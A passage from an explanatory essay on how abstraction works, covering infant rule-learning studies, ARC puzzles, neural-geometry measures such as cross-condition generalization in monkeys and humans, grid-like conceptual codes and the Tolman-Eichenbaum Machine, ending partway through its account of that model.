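# Abstract Thought in Machines: How Abstraction Works and Whether It Can Be Reproduced

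## What abstraction is and what would count as explaining it

Abstraction is the ability to set aside the details of particular cases and reason about what those cases share. People use it when they apply a rule of grammar to a verb they have just learned, or notice that two family quarrels follow the same pattern. Abstraction has been a goal of artificial intelligence research from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) hoped, among other things, to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". They conjectured that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Under the heading "Neuron Nets", they also asked how a set of hypothetical neurons could be arranged to form concepts.

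Any account of what mechanism produces abstraction, and whether engineers can reproduce it in a machine, depends on what one means by abstraction and what kind of description would satisfy the Dartmouth conjecture.

### What an abstraction keeps

Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, adopt the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Christian Hoyos's definition of abstraction as making a concept less specific so that it applies more widely. Their example is the "central force system", a concept that covers both the solar system and the schoolbook picture of an atom because it leaves open what is at the centre, what orbits it and what force acts between them. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, emphasizes use. On her account, a person abstracts a concept by extending it to new situations, including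 ones far removed from perception, as English speakers do when they talk about the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap.

Neither definition specifies which details can be dropped. A stricter definition does, by treating an abstraction as a many-to-one mapping that preserves the answers to a class of questions. Let X be a set of cases and Q a class of questions about them. A mapping f from X to a set of descriptions is an abstraction for Q if it sends at least two different cases to the same description and if, whenever f(x) = f(y), every question in Q has the same answer for x and y. Knowing f(x) is then enough to answer every question in Q about x. The London Underground map drops distances and the bends in the tunnels but keeps the order of the stations. It is excellent for choosing a line and poor for deciding whether to walk, so whether it is a good abstraction depends on Q. Sending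 every case to a single description also meets the definition, but only if every question in Q has the same answer for all cases. Most useful abstractions preserve answers only approximately. The central force picture, for example, gets a good deal about electrons wrong.

The mapping can keep a category, a relation, a rule or a structure, and the kind affects how much machinery is needed. A category, such as "dog" or "vowel", sorts single items by properties that each has on its own. A relation, such as "same as" or "left of", holds between items, so a system has to take in at least two of them to detect it. A rule, such as "the third syllable repeats the second", states how items must be related, or what to do with them, whatever the items are. Using a rule requires variable binding, which means temporarily tying a particular item to a role in the rule, and how neurons do this is unsolved.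 A structure, such as a family tree, is a connected set of relations, and it allows someone who understands one domain to draw inferences about another.

Abstraction is more than generalizing to similar cases. A program trained on a million photographs of dogs may label a new one correctly just by measuring how similar it is to the others. Testing for abstraction therefore requires cases where surface similarity and the underlying rule give different answers. For example, the string "ga ti ti" follows the same pattern as "wo fe fe", though they have no syllables in common. A system that relies on surface similarity will instead group it with "ga ti ga", which starts with the same two syllables but follows a different pattern. Petersen and colleagues explain that Gentner calls a match "mere appearance" when the attributes agree but the relations do not, and an "analogy" when the reverse is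 true. Correct behaviour on cases that differ systematically from those in training is called out-of-distribution generalization. Abstraction is one way to achieve it, though perhaps not the only one.

### The ABA/ABB rule

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants can learn a rule from strings of syllables. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Sixteen infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable strings, which followed the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") for some infants and ABB ("ga ti ti") for others. They then heard test strings made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", some of which followed the familiar pattern and some of which did not. Each string played from beside a light for as long as the infant kept looking that way, up to a limit. The experimenters took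 longer looking during inconsistent strings as a sign that the infant had noticed something new.

Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent strings, by 40% on average. A further experiment used syllables chosen so that the infants could not rely on sequences of phonetic features, and 15 of 16 again looked longer at the inconsistent strings. Because an infant could tell ABA from ABB just by noticing an immediate repetition, another experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent pattern.

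The argument depended on the new syllables, because a learner that only tracks how often one syllable follows another has no statistics for "wo fe fe". Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants also manipulate variables. The result counted against the simple recurrent network, a type of artificial network popular at the time, which Marcus had argued cannot represent variables. The paper received over a thousand citations and was included in textbooks.

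The finding has not held up well. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. They found that infants were most likely to learn when the stimuli were meaningful to them, such as speech or pictures of animals, and they worried about small samples and a bias towards publishing positive results. Visser and colleagues put the average effect in that analysis at 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the first 1999 experiment. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second 1999 experiment as closely as they could, using the original recordings with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds during inconsistent strings and 6.52 during consistent ones, and the data were about three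 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. However, two of the laboratories had technical faults, and the synthetic English syllables may have been so strange to Dutch infants that they spent their two minutes of listening on the sounds rather than the order.

That last excuse is hard to make for the study by Visser and colleagues. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old, of whom 650 entered the analysis, using new syllables chosen to be distinguishable across many languages. In simulations run beforehand, 400 infants were enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation more than nine times in ten. The rule had no significant effect on the infants' looking, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that there was no effect. Age, multilingual exposure and the method of testing made no significant difference, and 30 of the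 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning when analysed separately. A follow-up preprint, *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, covers 86 of these infants who were retested six months later and reports no evidence of rule learning at either age.

Infants might learn the rule without it changing how long they look, so a null result on looking times doesn't quite show that they failed to learn it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ManyBabies collaboration's first decade, points out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. The collaboration is now also testing rule learning with measures of brain activity and pupil size. But the 1999 experiments relied on looking times too, so this ambiguity is no reason to dismiss the null results and keep the positive one.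 It is still unproven that seven-month-olds learn the rule, and the best evidence leans against it. The task remains useful because any adult can see the pattern in the strings, and it is about the simplest problem that can't be solved by remembering particular items.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

The form of the ABA/ABB rule is simple and its ingredients never change. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is harder in that respect, because each puzzle has a rule of its own. The solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, and then a new input for which it must produce the output, correct in every cell. How well AI systems do on such puzzles, and what their scores mean, is disputed. Here is a small invented one, with dots for empty cells and letters for blue, red and green:

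```
Pair 1                      Pair 2                      New grid
. . . . R     . . . . .     G . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
. B B . .  →  . R R . .     . . . . .  →  . . . . .     . G G . .  →  ?
. B B . .     . R R . .     . . B B B     . . G G G     . . G . .
. . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . B
```

Most people will say that the block takes the colour of the lone cell and the lone cell disappears, so the answer is a blue block of three cells where the green one was. In terms of the definition above, the solver has mapped each input grid to the block's position and shape plus the lone cell's colour. The solver has discarded the block's original colour and the lone cell's position, neither of which affects the output.

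Both pairs also fit a rule in which blue cells take the other colour in the grid and cells of that other colour vanish. Applied to the new grid, this rule leaves a single green cell in the corner. The two pairs don't rule it out, though a third pair with a yellow block would. Petersen and colleagues describe the same problem with letter strings. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people change "lmn" to "lmo", but "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example and gives "lmd". Several rules always fit a finite set of examples, so explaining abstraction requires explaining why a solver prefers the rule about blocks and lone cells to the one about blue. Brevity doesn't obviously explain the preference, since the two rules are about equally short. Some of the preference must come from what the solver already assumes about objects.

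### What a mechanism has to explain

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in the early 1980s that one can explain any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. For the ABB rule, the computation takes three syllables and returns "yes" if the second and third match and differ from the first. One procedure for this stores each syllable briefly and compares it with the next. Another looks the string up in a table of all the strings heard so far. The two procedures give the same answers for familiar strings, but the table has no entry for a new string such as "wo fe fe". The hardware might be neurons or a chip.

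A mechanical explanation of abstraction would need to cover three levels. At the level of computation, it would state which details the system drops, which questions the system can still answer, and why dropping them is useful. At the level of procedure, it would specify the representations and the steps, including how the system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new item. At the level of hardware, it would identify the neurons or weights that carry out those steps, well enough to predict what goes wrong when someone interferes with them. Explaining the brain requires all three levels. Rebuilding the ability on other hardware might require only the computation and a procedure, unless the procedure depends on something that only neurons can do. Most people who build AI systems work on the assumption that it does not.

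### Networks, and evidence about what is inside them

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through connections called synapses. When enough signals arrive together, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse. Learning changes the strength of the synapses. If an experimenter counts the pulses from each of a hundred neurons, the activity at any moment is a list of a hundred numbers, or a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. A representation is a pattern of such activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses.

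Artificial neural networks keep this outline but little else of the biology. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a bias b, and applies a simple function φ to the sum, giving the output y = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

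Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into pieces and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A head at position i scores each position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ to the stream at i, where vⱼ is a vector computed from position j. The scores can depend on the content at a position or on where the position is. Suppose each syllable takes one position and a head always puts its full weight on the previous position. At the "fe" of "wo fe", that head fetches "wo", and it would fetch any other syllable in that position, which is what continuing an ABA string requires. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model does anything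 like this.

People often confuse two kinds of experiment. One is decoding, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to read a variable, such as "ABA or ABB", from recorded activity. Success shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, one could read a car's speed from the trembling of its mirror, but holding the mirror still would not slow the car. A powerful enough classifier might also work out the pattern from the raw syllables, and its success would then reflect its own abilities more than the network's.

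Causal evidence comes from changing the activity and watching what happens. In a brain, researchers can stimulate or silence cells. In an artificial network, they can use activation patching, which replaces part of the activity on one input with activity recorded on another. For example, a model reads several ABA strings followed by "wo fe" and predicts "wo". A researcher then repeats that run, but copies in activity from a run on ABB strings followed by "ga ti". If the prediction changes to "ti", the copied activity was carrying a particular answer. If it changes to "fe", which never occurred in the other run, the activity was carrying the rule.

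## How neurons encode an abstract variable

The simplest way for a brain to represent an abstraction would be to dedicate one neuron to it. That neuron might fire fast whenever a certain rule applies and slowly when it doesn't, whatever pictures the animal is looking at. Its firing rate would then indicate the rule regardless of the pictures. Neuroscientists have found neurons that come close to this, but most are less selective, and the leading account of abstraction in the brain concerns the joint activity of many neurons.

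### Cells for rules and cells for people

In 2001 Jonathan Wallis, Kathleen Anderson and Earl Miller reported that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys signal which rule applies. This region lies behind the forehead, and people with damage to it often have trouble following rules. A monkey saw one picture and, after a delay, another. Under one rule it had to respond if the pictures were the same, and under the other if they were different. A cue, such as a drop of juice or a tone, indicated which rule applied. Each rule had cues from different senses, so that the experimenters could distinguish a cell that signalled the rule from one that reacted to juice. The monkeys could apply both rules to new pictures, and more prefrontal neurons signalled the current rule than any other feature of the task. Some cells fired faster under "same" and others under "different", whatever the pictures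 were.

A cell like this signals which rule applies but doesn't compare the pictures, so its activity doesn't explain how the brain detects that two things are the same.

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found a different kind of abstract cell in people. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. One neuron fired for very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, so the trigger need not resemble the person. Researchers now call these concept cells. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells that responded to a particular noun became active again when the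 patient read a pronoun that referred to it.

*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) concludes that largely separate groups of neurons represent a concept and the context in which it comes up, and that the two groups work together in memory. The researchers recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pairs of pictures under five different questions, such as "Bigger?". They found 597 neurons that responded to particular pictures and 200 that responded to the context. Together, these groups made up at most about a quarter of the recorded neurons. Concept cells and rule cells exist, but they are a minority, so an account of abstraction also has to cover the remaining neurons.

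### Most cells mix several variables

Suppose an animal meets two stimuli, A and B, in two contexts, 1 and 2. Let c be −1 in context 1 and +1 in context 2, and let s be −1 for A and +1 for B. The average firing rate r of any neuron in the four conditions then fits the formula

r = r₀ + αc + βs + γcs

where r₀ is the neuron's overall average and the other three coefficients describe what moves it. A pure context cell has β = γ = 0. If α and β are both non-zero and γ is zero, the cell mixes the two variables linearly, which means that each adds its own amount regardless of the other. If γ is not zero, the effect of the stimulus depends on the context, and the mixing is nonlinear.

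Neurons in the prefrontal cortex usually respond to a mix of variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this mixing is useful. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember which two pictures they had seen and in what order. Nonlinear mixing spread the activity patterns for different conditions over many dimensions, so a simple readout could produce many different responses from the same cells. The number of dimensions dropped when the monkeys made mistakes.

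A cell that mixes variables is ambiguous by itself. Take two linear mixers, neuron 1 with r = 8 + 2c + 2s and neuron 2 with r = 8 + 2c − 2s, both in pulses per second:

| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, stimulus A | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Context 2, stimulus A | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Context 1, stimulus B | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Context 2, stimulus B | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Neuron 1 can fire at 8 in either context, depending on the stimulus, and so can neuron 2. But the sum of their firing rates is 12 in context 1 and 20 in context 2, whatever the stimulus. The pair therefore encodes context abstractly, although neither neuron does so alone.

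### When a decoder transfers

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a definition in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They use a linear decoder, which multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. They train the decoder on some conditions and test it on others, whereas the usual test uses new trials from the same conditions. A variable is defined as abstract if the decoder reads it in the unseen conditions better than it would if the activity patterns were at random positions. They call the decoder's accuracy on the unseen conditions cross-condition generalization performance, or CCGP.

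The two neurons in the table pass this test. Plotting the rate of neuron 1 against that of neuron 2 puts the four conditions at the corners of a tilted square. A context decoder trained only on stimulus A separates (4, 8) from (8, 12) along the line halfway between them, where the rates sum to 16. For stimulus B the sums are 12 and 20, so the decoder also identifies both of its contexts correctly.

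The parallelism score explains why this works. Switching from context 1 to context 2 moves the activity by (8, 12) − (4, 8) = (4, 4) if the stimulus is A, and by (12, 8) − (8, 4) = (4, 4) if it is B. These are the coding directions for context. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between them:

PS = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are identical, so the score is 1. With more conditions there are several ways to pair the patterns, and Bernardi and colleagues report the pairing with the highest score.

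Now suppose four neurons each fire at 8 in a different condition and are silent in the other three. The four patterns are mutually orthogonal. A context decoder trained on stimulus A learns to compare the neuron for "context 1 with A" with the neuron for "context 2 with A". When B appears, both neurons are silent, so the decoder's output depends only on noise and is right half the time, which is chance. The coding directions are (−8, 8, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, −8, 8) for B. Their dot product is 0, so the parallelism score is also 0.

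Yet a decoder trained on all four conditions can read context perfectly from these four neurons, because it only has to learn which two neurons belong to each context. This is the neural version of the lookup table for syllable strings. The arrangement is less artificial than it looks, since random patterns across many neurons are also nearly orthogonal.

The result of the test depends on which conditions the decoder trains on. If it trains only on "context 1 with A" and "context 2 with B", context and stimulus change together, so the decoder cannot distinguish them. On the square, it then performs at chance on the remaining two conditions. Bernardi and colleagues average over every way of choosing the training conditions, so a square of four conditions would score 75%. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube, training on three conditions from each context removes the ambiguity.

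### What the square cannot do

The orthogonal patterns, in turn, allow a linear readout to solve a task that the square does not. Suppose the correct response reverses with the context, so that the animal must release a button for A in context 1 and for B in context 2, and keep holding it otherwise. A linear readout then has to put "1 with A" and "2 with B" on one side of its threshold and the other two conditions on the other side. This grouping is an exclusive OR. In the square, the rates for the first two conditions add up to (4, 8) + (12, 8) = (16, 16), and those for the other two add up to (8, 12) + (8, 4) = (16, 16). Any weighted sum of the rates therefore has the same average over both groups, so no threshold can separate them. With the orthogonal patterns, the readout can separate the groups by giving each condition its own weight.

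A geometry with few dimensions lets the animal apply what it knows about context to a new stimulus, but it limits the responses that a simple readout can produce. With many dimensions, any response is possible, but the animal must learn each case separately. Bernardi and colleagues measure flexibility by shattering dimensionality, the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all the ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. When each variable has its own direction, as in the square, shattering dimensionality can fall exponentially as the number of conditions grows.

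The trade-off is less severe than it sounds. A third neuron with r = 1 + cs, added to the original pair, fires at 2 for "1 with A" and "2 with B" and is silent otherwise. It is a nonlinear mixer, the kind of neuron that Rigotti and colleagues emphasized. It lifts two opposite corners of the square out of its plane, and the animal can read the exclusive OR from it. A context decoder trained on A still classifies B correctly, though by a smaller margin, and the parallelism score falls only to 0.78. The decoder keeps working as long as the corners are lifted by less than the length of the square's side.

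| Arrangement of the four patterns | Context decoder trained on A, tested on B | Parallelism score for context | Equal groupings a linear decoder can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one per context | correct | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Square | correct | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Square with two corners lifted | correct if noise is low | 0.78 | 3 of 3 |
| Mutually orthogonal | chance | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Many people picture abstraction as the clusters in the first row, where the brain represents everything in a category the same way. These clusters make context easy to read, but the animal can no longer tell the stimuli apart.

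### Monkeys and a hidden context

To find out which arrangement brains use, Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on four familiar fractal images. For each image, the correct response was either to release a button or to keep holding it. A correct response earned juice for two of the images and nothing for the other two. The task had two contexts, each with its own set of correct responses and outcomes for the four images. The context changed without any signal after 50 to 70 trials. Nothing visible distinguished the contexts, and trials of the same context had in common only that they tended to occur together.

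Just after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance on the first image, because they were still following the old context. They then did better than chance on the other three images, which they had not yet seen in the new context. An animal that had to relearn each image separately could not do this. Once a monkey had made this kind of inference, it was right on about 90% of the remaining trials in that context.

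The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer side of the frontal lobe) and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex (on its inner side). The eight combinations of context and image can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each division is a variable that the neurons might carry. Just before an image had any effect, a decoder could read most of these variables in every area, but very few were abstract. The variables with the highest CCGP in all three areas were the context and whether the previous trial had brought a reward. The action on the previous trial was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, though a decoder could still read it there.

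After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder identified the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, while CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, ordinary decoding accuracy was about the same, but CCGP was around 80%. Decoding accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases. The geometry also changed within a second or so, which suggests that a brain area can represent a variable abstractly at one stage of a task and not at another.

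The overall arrangement resembled the lifted square. Bernardi and colleagues simulated perfectly factorized activity, with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and adjusted its sides to match the measured CCGP. In every area, significantly more groupings were readable from the real activity than from any of the 100 simulations. The monkeys' neurons carried several variables in abstract form at once and still kept most combinations readable.

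It is less clear whether the monkeys relied on this geometry. On error trials, CCGP for context dropped significantly in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding showed no significant drop, and Bernardi and colleagues took this contrast as a sign that behaviour depends on the format of the information as well as its presence. But the average drops in ordinary decoding were 0.069 in the hippocampus and 0.063 and 0.053 in the prefrontal areas. The prefrontal drops were nearly as large as those in CCGP, and their uncertainty was about three times as great. The data link abstract geometry to correct behaviour, but they don't rule out a link between ordinary decodability and correct behaviour, and recordings alone cannot establish that the geometry causes the behaviour.

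Bernardi and colleagues also asked how such a geometry could arise. They trained a small artificial network on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report both whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four, only these two had CCGP above chance in the last layer before the output, though a decoder could read all 35 almost perfectly. Training the network to report a variable was enough to make its representation of that variable abstract, though nobody had designed it to do so. A second network, trained by reward on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, came to represent the hidden context abstractly in a considerable fraction of runs, even though no output unit had to report it.

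### People who worked out the context

The monkeys had practised extensively before the recordings began, so the data could not show an abstraction forming. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Hristos Courellis and colleagues followed people as they learned a similar task. *The shape of our thoughts*, written by members of the team, describes recordings from more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 patients. As with the patients who had concept cells, doctors had implanted the electrodes to find the source of epileptic seizures, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

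Each patient saw images one at a time and pressed left or right. A correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents, depending on the image. Two hidden contexts determined both the right answer and the reward, and the context switched without warning. The patients learned at their own pace, some over several sessions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026), which applies the same measures to language models, adopts Courellis and colleagues' criterion that a session shows inference if the person performs better than chance on the trial right after the first error following a switch. Someone who has understood the task will reverse the answer for an image they have not yet seen in the new context, while someone who has memorized the answers one by one will get it wrong.

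In sessions where patients made inferences, their hippocampal neurons encoded the hidden context, and CCGP was above chance for both the context and the stimuli. This structure was absent in the other sessions. The firing rates and tuning of hippocampal cells also changed markedly with learning. So an abstract representation of a context that patients had never been shown appeared along with the behaviour that required it. This is better evidence than the monkeys' errors, because the geometry was absent before learning and present afterwards.

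The team found these effects only in the hippocampus, not in the other areas it monitored, which included the medial frontal cortex, the amygdala and part of the temporal cortex. In the monkeys, prefrontal areas also represented context abstractly. The difference could be due to species or to practice, since the monkeys had practiced the task far longer than the patients.

In some sessions the patients received verbal instructions explaining the responses and rewards in both contexts. In others they had to learn everything by trial and error. Hippocampal activity developed the same geometric properties either way, a result no experiment on monkeys could have found. If a few sentences can set up the abstract format, the brain does not need to build it slowly over many rewarded trials. It must be able to use structure it already has or quickly assemble new structure from a description.

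### One map for oneself and others

An experimenter invented the left-or-right and 5-or-25-cent variables. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) looked for abstraction in a more natural setting, where a person has to track several moving things. Their example is a child playing tag who sees a friend slip on a muddy patch and then avoids it. To do this, her brain must keep her own position separate from her friend's, yet apply what it learns about one to the other.

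Researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase prey, shown as fleeing coloured squares, around a screen. Most trials had two prey, and the player could choose which to pursue. Five patients also had a predator to avoid. About 29% of the neurons tracked the player's own position, 26% tracked the position of the prey the player went on to catch, and 19% tracked that of the other prey. Many cells tracked more than one of these positions, and there was no sign of separate groups of cells for each. Such mixing, also found in monkeys, is evidently common in the human hippocampus.

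The maps were largely separate at the population level. Chericoni and colleagues took the ten directions in activity space that captured most of the variation in the map of the player's own position. These directions accounted for 71% of the variation in that map, but only 12% in the map of the chosen prey and 10% in the map of the other prey. Someone reading the activity could therefore tell whose position a change in firing represented. The maps were still related, since within their separate subspaces, a linear transformation of the player's own map predicted part of the chosen prey's map, with an R² of 0.29 on positions left out of the fit. The same analysis between the maps of the two prey gave an R² of 0.85.

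That relation alone does not make position abstract, because a decoder built for one map might fail on another until someone applied the transformation. So the researchers trained a decoder to tell whether the player was on the left or right of the screen and applied it unchanged to the prey. It was right 73% of the time for the chosen prey but only 32% for the other prey, where chance was 50%. Accuracy that far below chance means the neurons encoded left and right for the other prey along a related direction but with the sign reversed. In a smaller group of patients with eye-tracking, a decoder trained on where the person was looking transferred to the player's position with 79% accuracy and to the chosen prey's with 62%, but not significantly to the other prey's.

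Chericoni and colleagues stretch the definition of generalization by including the reversed case, which they count as generalization with an inverted axis. A brain area that used the decoder unchanged would be wrong about the second prey two times in three, and to do better it would need to know when to flip the answer. The game may also contribute to the pattern. A player in pursuit is often on the same side of the screen as the prey being chased, and the other prey may well be on the opposite side. The researchers' model of individual neurons allows for correlated positions by fitting them together, but the transfer test used firing rates sorted by position. Activity related to the player could therefore have helped the decoder succeed on one prey and fail systematically on the other. Making the positions vary independently in the game would help distinguish a shared code for space from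 a side effect of the chase.

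## How brains carry the structure of one task over to another

The neurons described so far carried a single variable, such as a hidden context, across the pictures or positions of one task. People also carry over whole structures from one situation to another. Someone who marries into a family already knows what an aunt is and only has to learn who the aunts are. The leading idea about how brains do this is the cognitive map, which the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s after watching rats in mazes. A cognitive map stores how places or situations connect separately from what they contain, so a brain can fill a known structure with new content. Bokeria, Henson and Mok (2021) point out in *Map-Like Representations of an Abstract Conceptual Space in the Human Brain* that Tolman meant the idea to cover much more than mazes.

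A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in one particular spot, and in another room it usually fires in an unrelated spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice, and in another room its lattice has the same spacing. Grid cells therefore seem to encode the structure of space, while place cells seem to encode what is where in a particular room.

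### Navigating a space of birds

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for a grid-like signal while people moved through a space unrelated to physical location. Each point in the space was a drawing of a bird with a certain neck length and leg length. The 28 volunteers first learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, according to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would have reached. The ratio of the change in the legs to the change in the neck set the direction of travel, so lengthening only the neck might be 0° and lengthening only the legs 90°.

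A scanner cannot detect single grid cells, because it measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. But the axes of a triangular lattice are 60° apart. If the grid cells in a region share an orientation, their combined activity might rise whenever the person travels along one of those axes:

signal = b₀ + b₁ cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of travel and φ is the orientation of the lattice in that person's brain. Researchers estimate φ from one scan and check whether the signal in another scan is stronger when θ is φ, φ + 60° and so on than when θ is halfway between those directions.

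Constantinescu and colleagues found this sixfold pattern in the entorhinal cortex, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and other regions, much the same set that shows it when people navigate real or virtual space. More importantly, the pattern's orientation agreed between scans taken within an hour of each other and between scans more than a week apart. In *Figure 2*, a note published with the study's whole-brain map, Constantinescu (2016) warned that the test behind the map probably overstates the effect, and explained that the team used the map only to choose regions for the comparison between scans.

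The experiment offers evidence on whether people organize concepts as a map, but because the volunteers worked with one set of birds throughout, it did not test whether they can reuse that map for something new.

### A map or a measure of similarity

In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, Mok and Love (2019) argue that such patterns can appear without any mechanism for navigation. They used a clustering model, which keeps a set of prototypes and adjusts them to fit the cases it is given. If the cases fill a flat area fairly evenly, the prototypes also spread out evenly, and units that respond to closeness to a prototype behave like place cells or grid cells. The model records how similar things are, has no coordinates, and would work the same way for categories such as furniture or diseases.

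Both accounts predict a grid for the birds, which varied along two continuous dimensions. Their predictions differ for concepts that have many dimensions and that people sample sparsely, which is probably true of most concepts. For these, Mok and Love's model loses the grid and forms something closer to ordinary human categories.

The sixfold signal depends on the direction of travel. A code for only the distance between two birds would not explain this, because it would not favour some directions over others, and the volunteers needed the direction to choose the right symbol. Mok and Love's account could still explain the signal, since their prototypes form a lattice with its own axes. The volunteers may also have solved the task without a map, by picturing the legs growing and recognizing the result.

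Later studies have not settled the matter. The vowel study reports non-hexagonal activity for vowel sounds, although phoneticians also describe vowels with two main dimensions. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* had people judge characters who varied in two social traits, and describes its evidence of grid-like activity as incomplete. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports that the grid-like signal changes near a conceptual goal, which would be odd if the signal provided a fixed set of coordinates. *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the map account. A signal in the parietal cortex rotated along with the map that people had to use, but lagged behind their behaviour. Because this code realigned after people had already transferred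 what they knew, it is very unlikely to have made the transfer possible, though a code elsewhere in the brain might have.

The same paper cites recordings from rodents and monkeys in which single entorhinal neurons tile abstract spaces, such as a range of sound frequencies. These recordings are stronger evidence than blood-flow measurements, but a smooth sweep through frequencies is also the kind of even sampling that produces a grid in a clustering model. A better test is whether the brain can use the code to infer a connection it has never experienced, which a list of similarities would not allow.

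### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) describes an artificial network that makes such inferences. The network is named after Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, a neuroscientist who studied memory for relations. Its only task is to predict what comes next. In a family tree, it receives a relation, such as "sister", and then an observation, the person that relation leads to. It never receives the tree as a whole.

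The network has three sets of units. The structural code g represents a position in the tree, regardless of who occupies it. The sensory code x represents the person. The conjunctive code p has one unit for each pairing of a structural unit with a sensory unit. Its activity is the product pᵢⱼ = gᵢxⱼ, so it is active only if both of those units are. Whittington and colleagues identify g with the medial entorhinal cortex (which contains grid cells), x with the lateral entorhinal cortex, and p with the hippocampus.

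Suppose the network starts at Bob, follows "sister" to Cat, and then follows "daughter" to Fran. At each step, in simplified form, it does the following:

1. The relation r moves the structural code. Each relation has its own weights W_r, and g_new = f(W_r g_old). The weights for "sister" turn the code for Bob's position into the code for his sister's position.
2. The new structural code retrieves whatever conjunction the network has stored for that position, and the network reads its prediction from it. On a first visit there is nothing to retrieve, so it cannot predict Cat.
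3. The observation arrives, and the network forms the conjunction of "Bob's sister's position" and "Cat".
4. The network stores the conjunction by strengthening the connections M between conjunctive units that are active together. This is called Hebbian learning, and one exposure is enough.

The network then starts again at Bob and receives the relation "niece", a link it has never followed in this family. If the weights for "niece" lead to the same structural code as "sister" followed by "daughter", the memory for that position returns Fran, which is the answer the trained network gave.

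The weights W must give each position its own code, so that memories from different positions don't interfere with each other, and must produce the same code for a position whichever route the network takes to it. In a family tree, "uncle" must have the same effect as "father" then "brother", but a different effect from "brother" then "father". On a flat map the order of two steps makes no difference, since north then east ends in the same place as east then north, so a family tree needs different weights from a map. Small errors in g also build up over a long walk. The network corrects them by using the current observation to look up positions where it made the same observation before.

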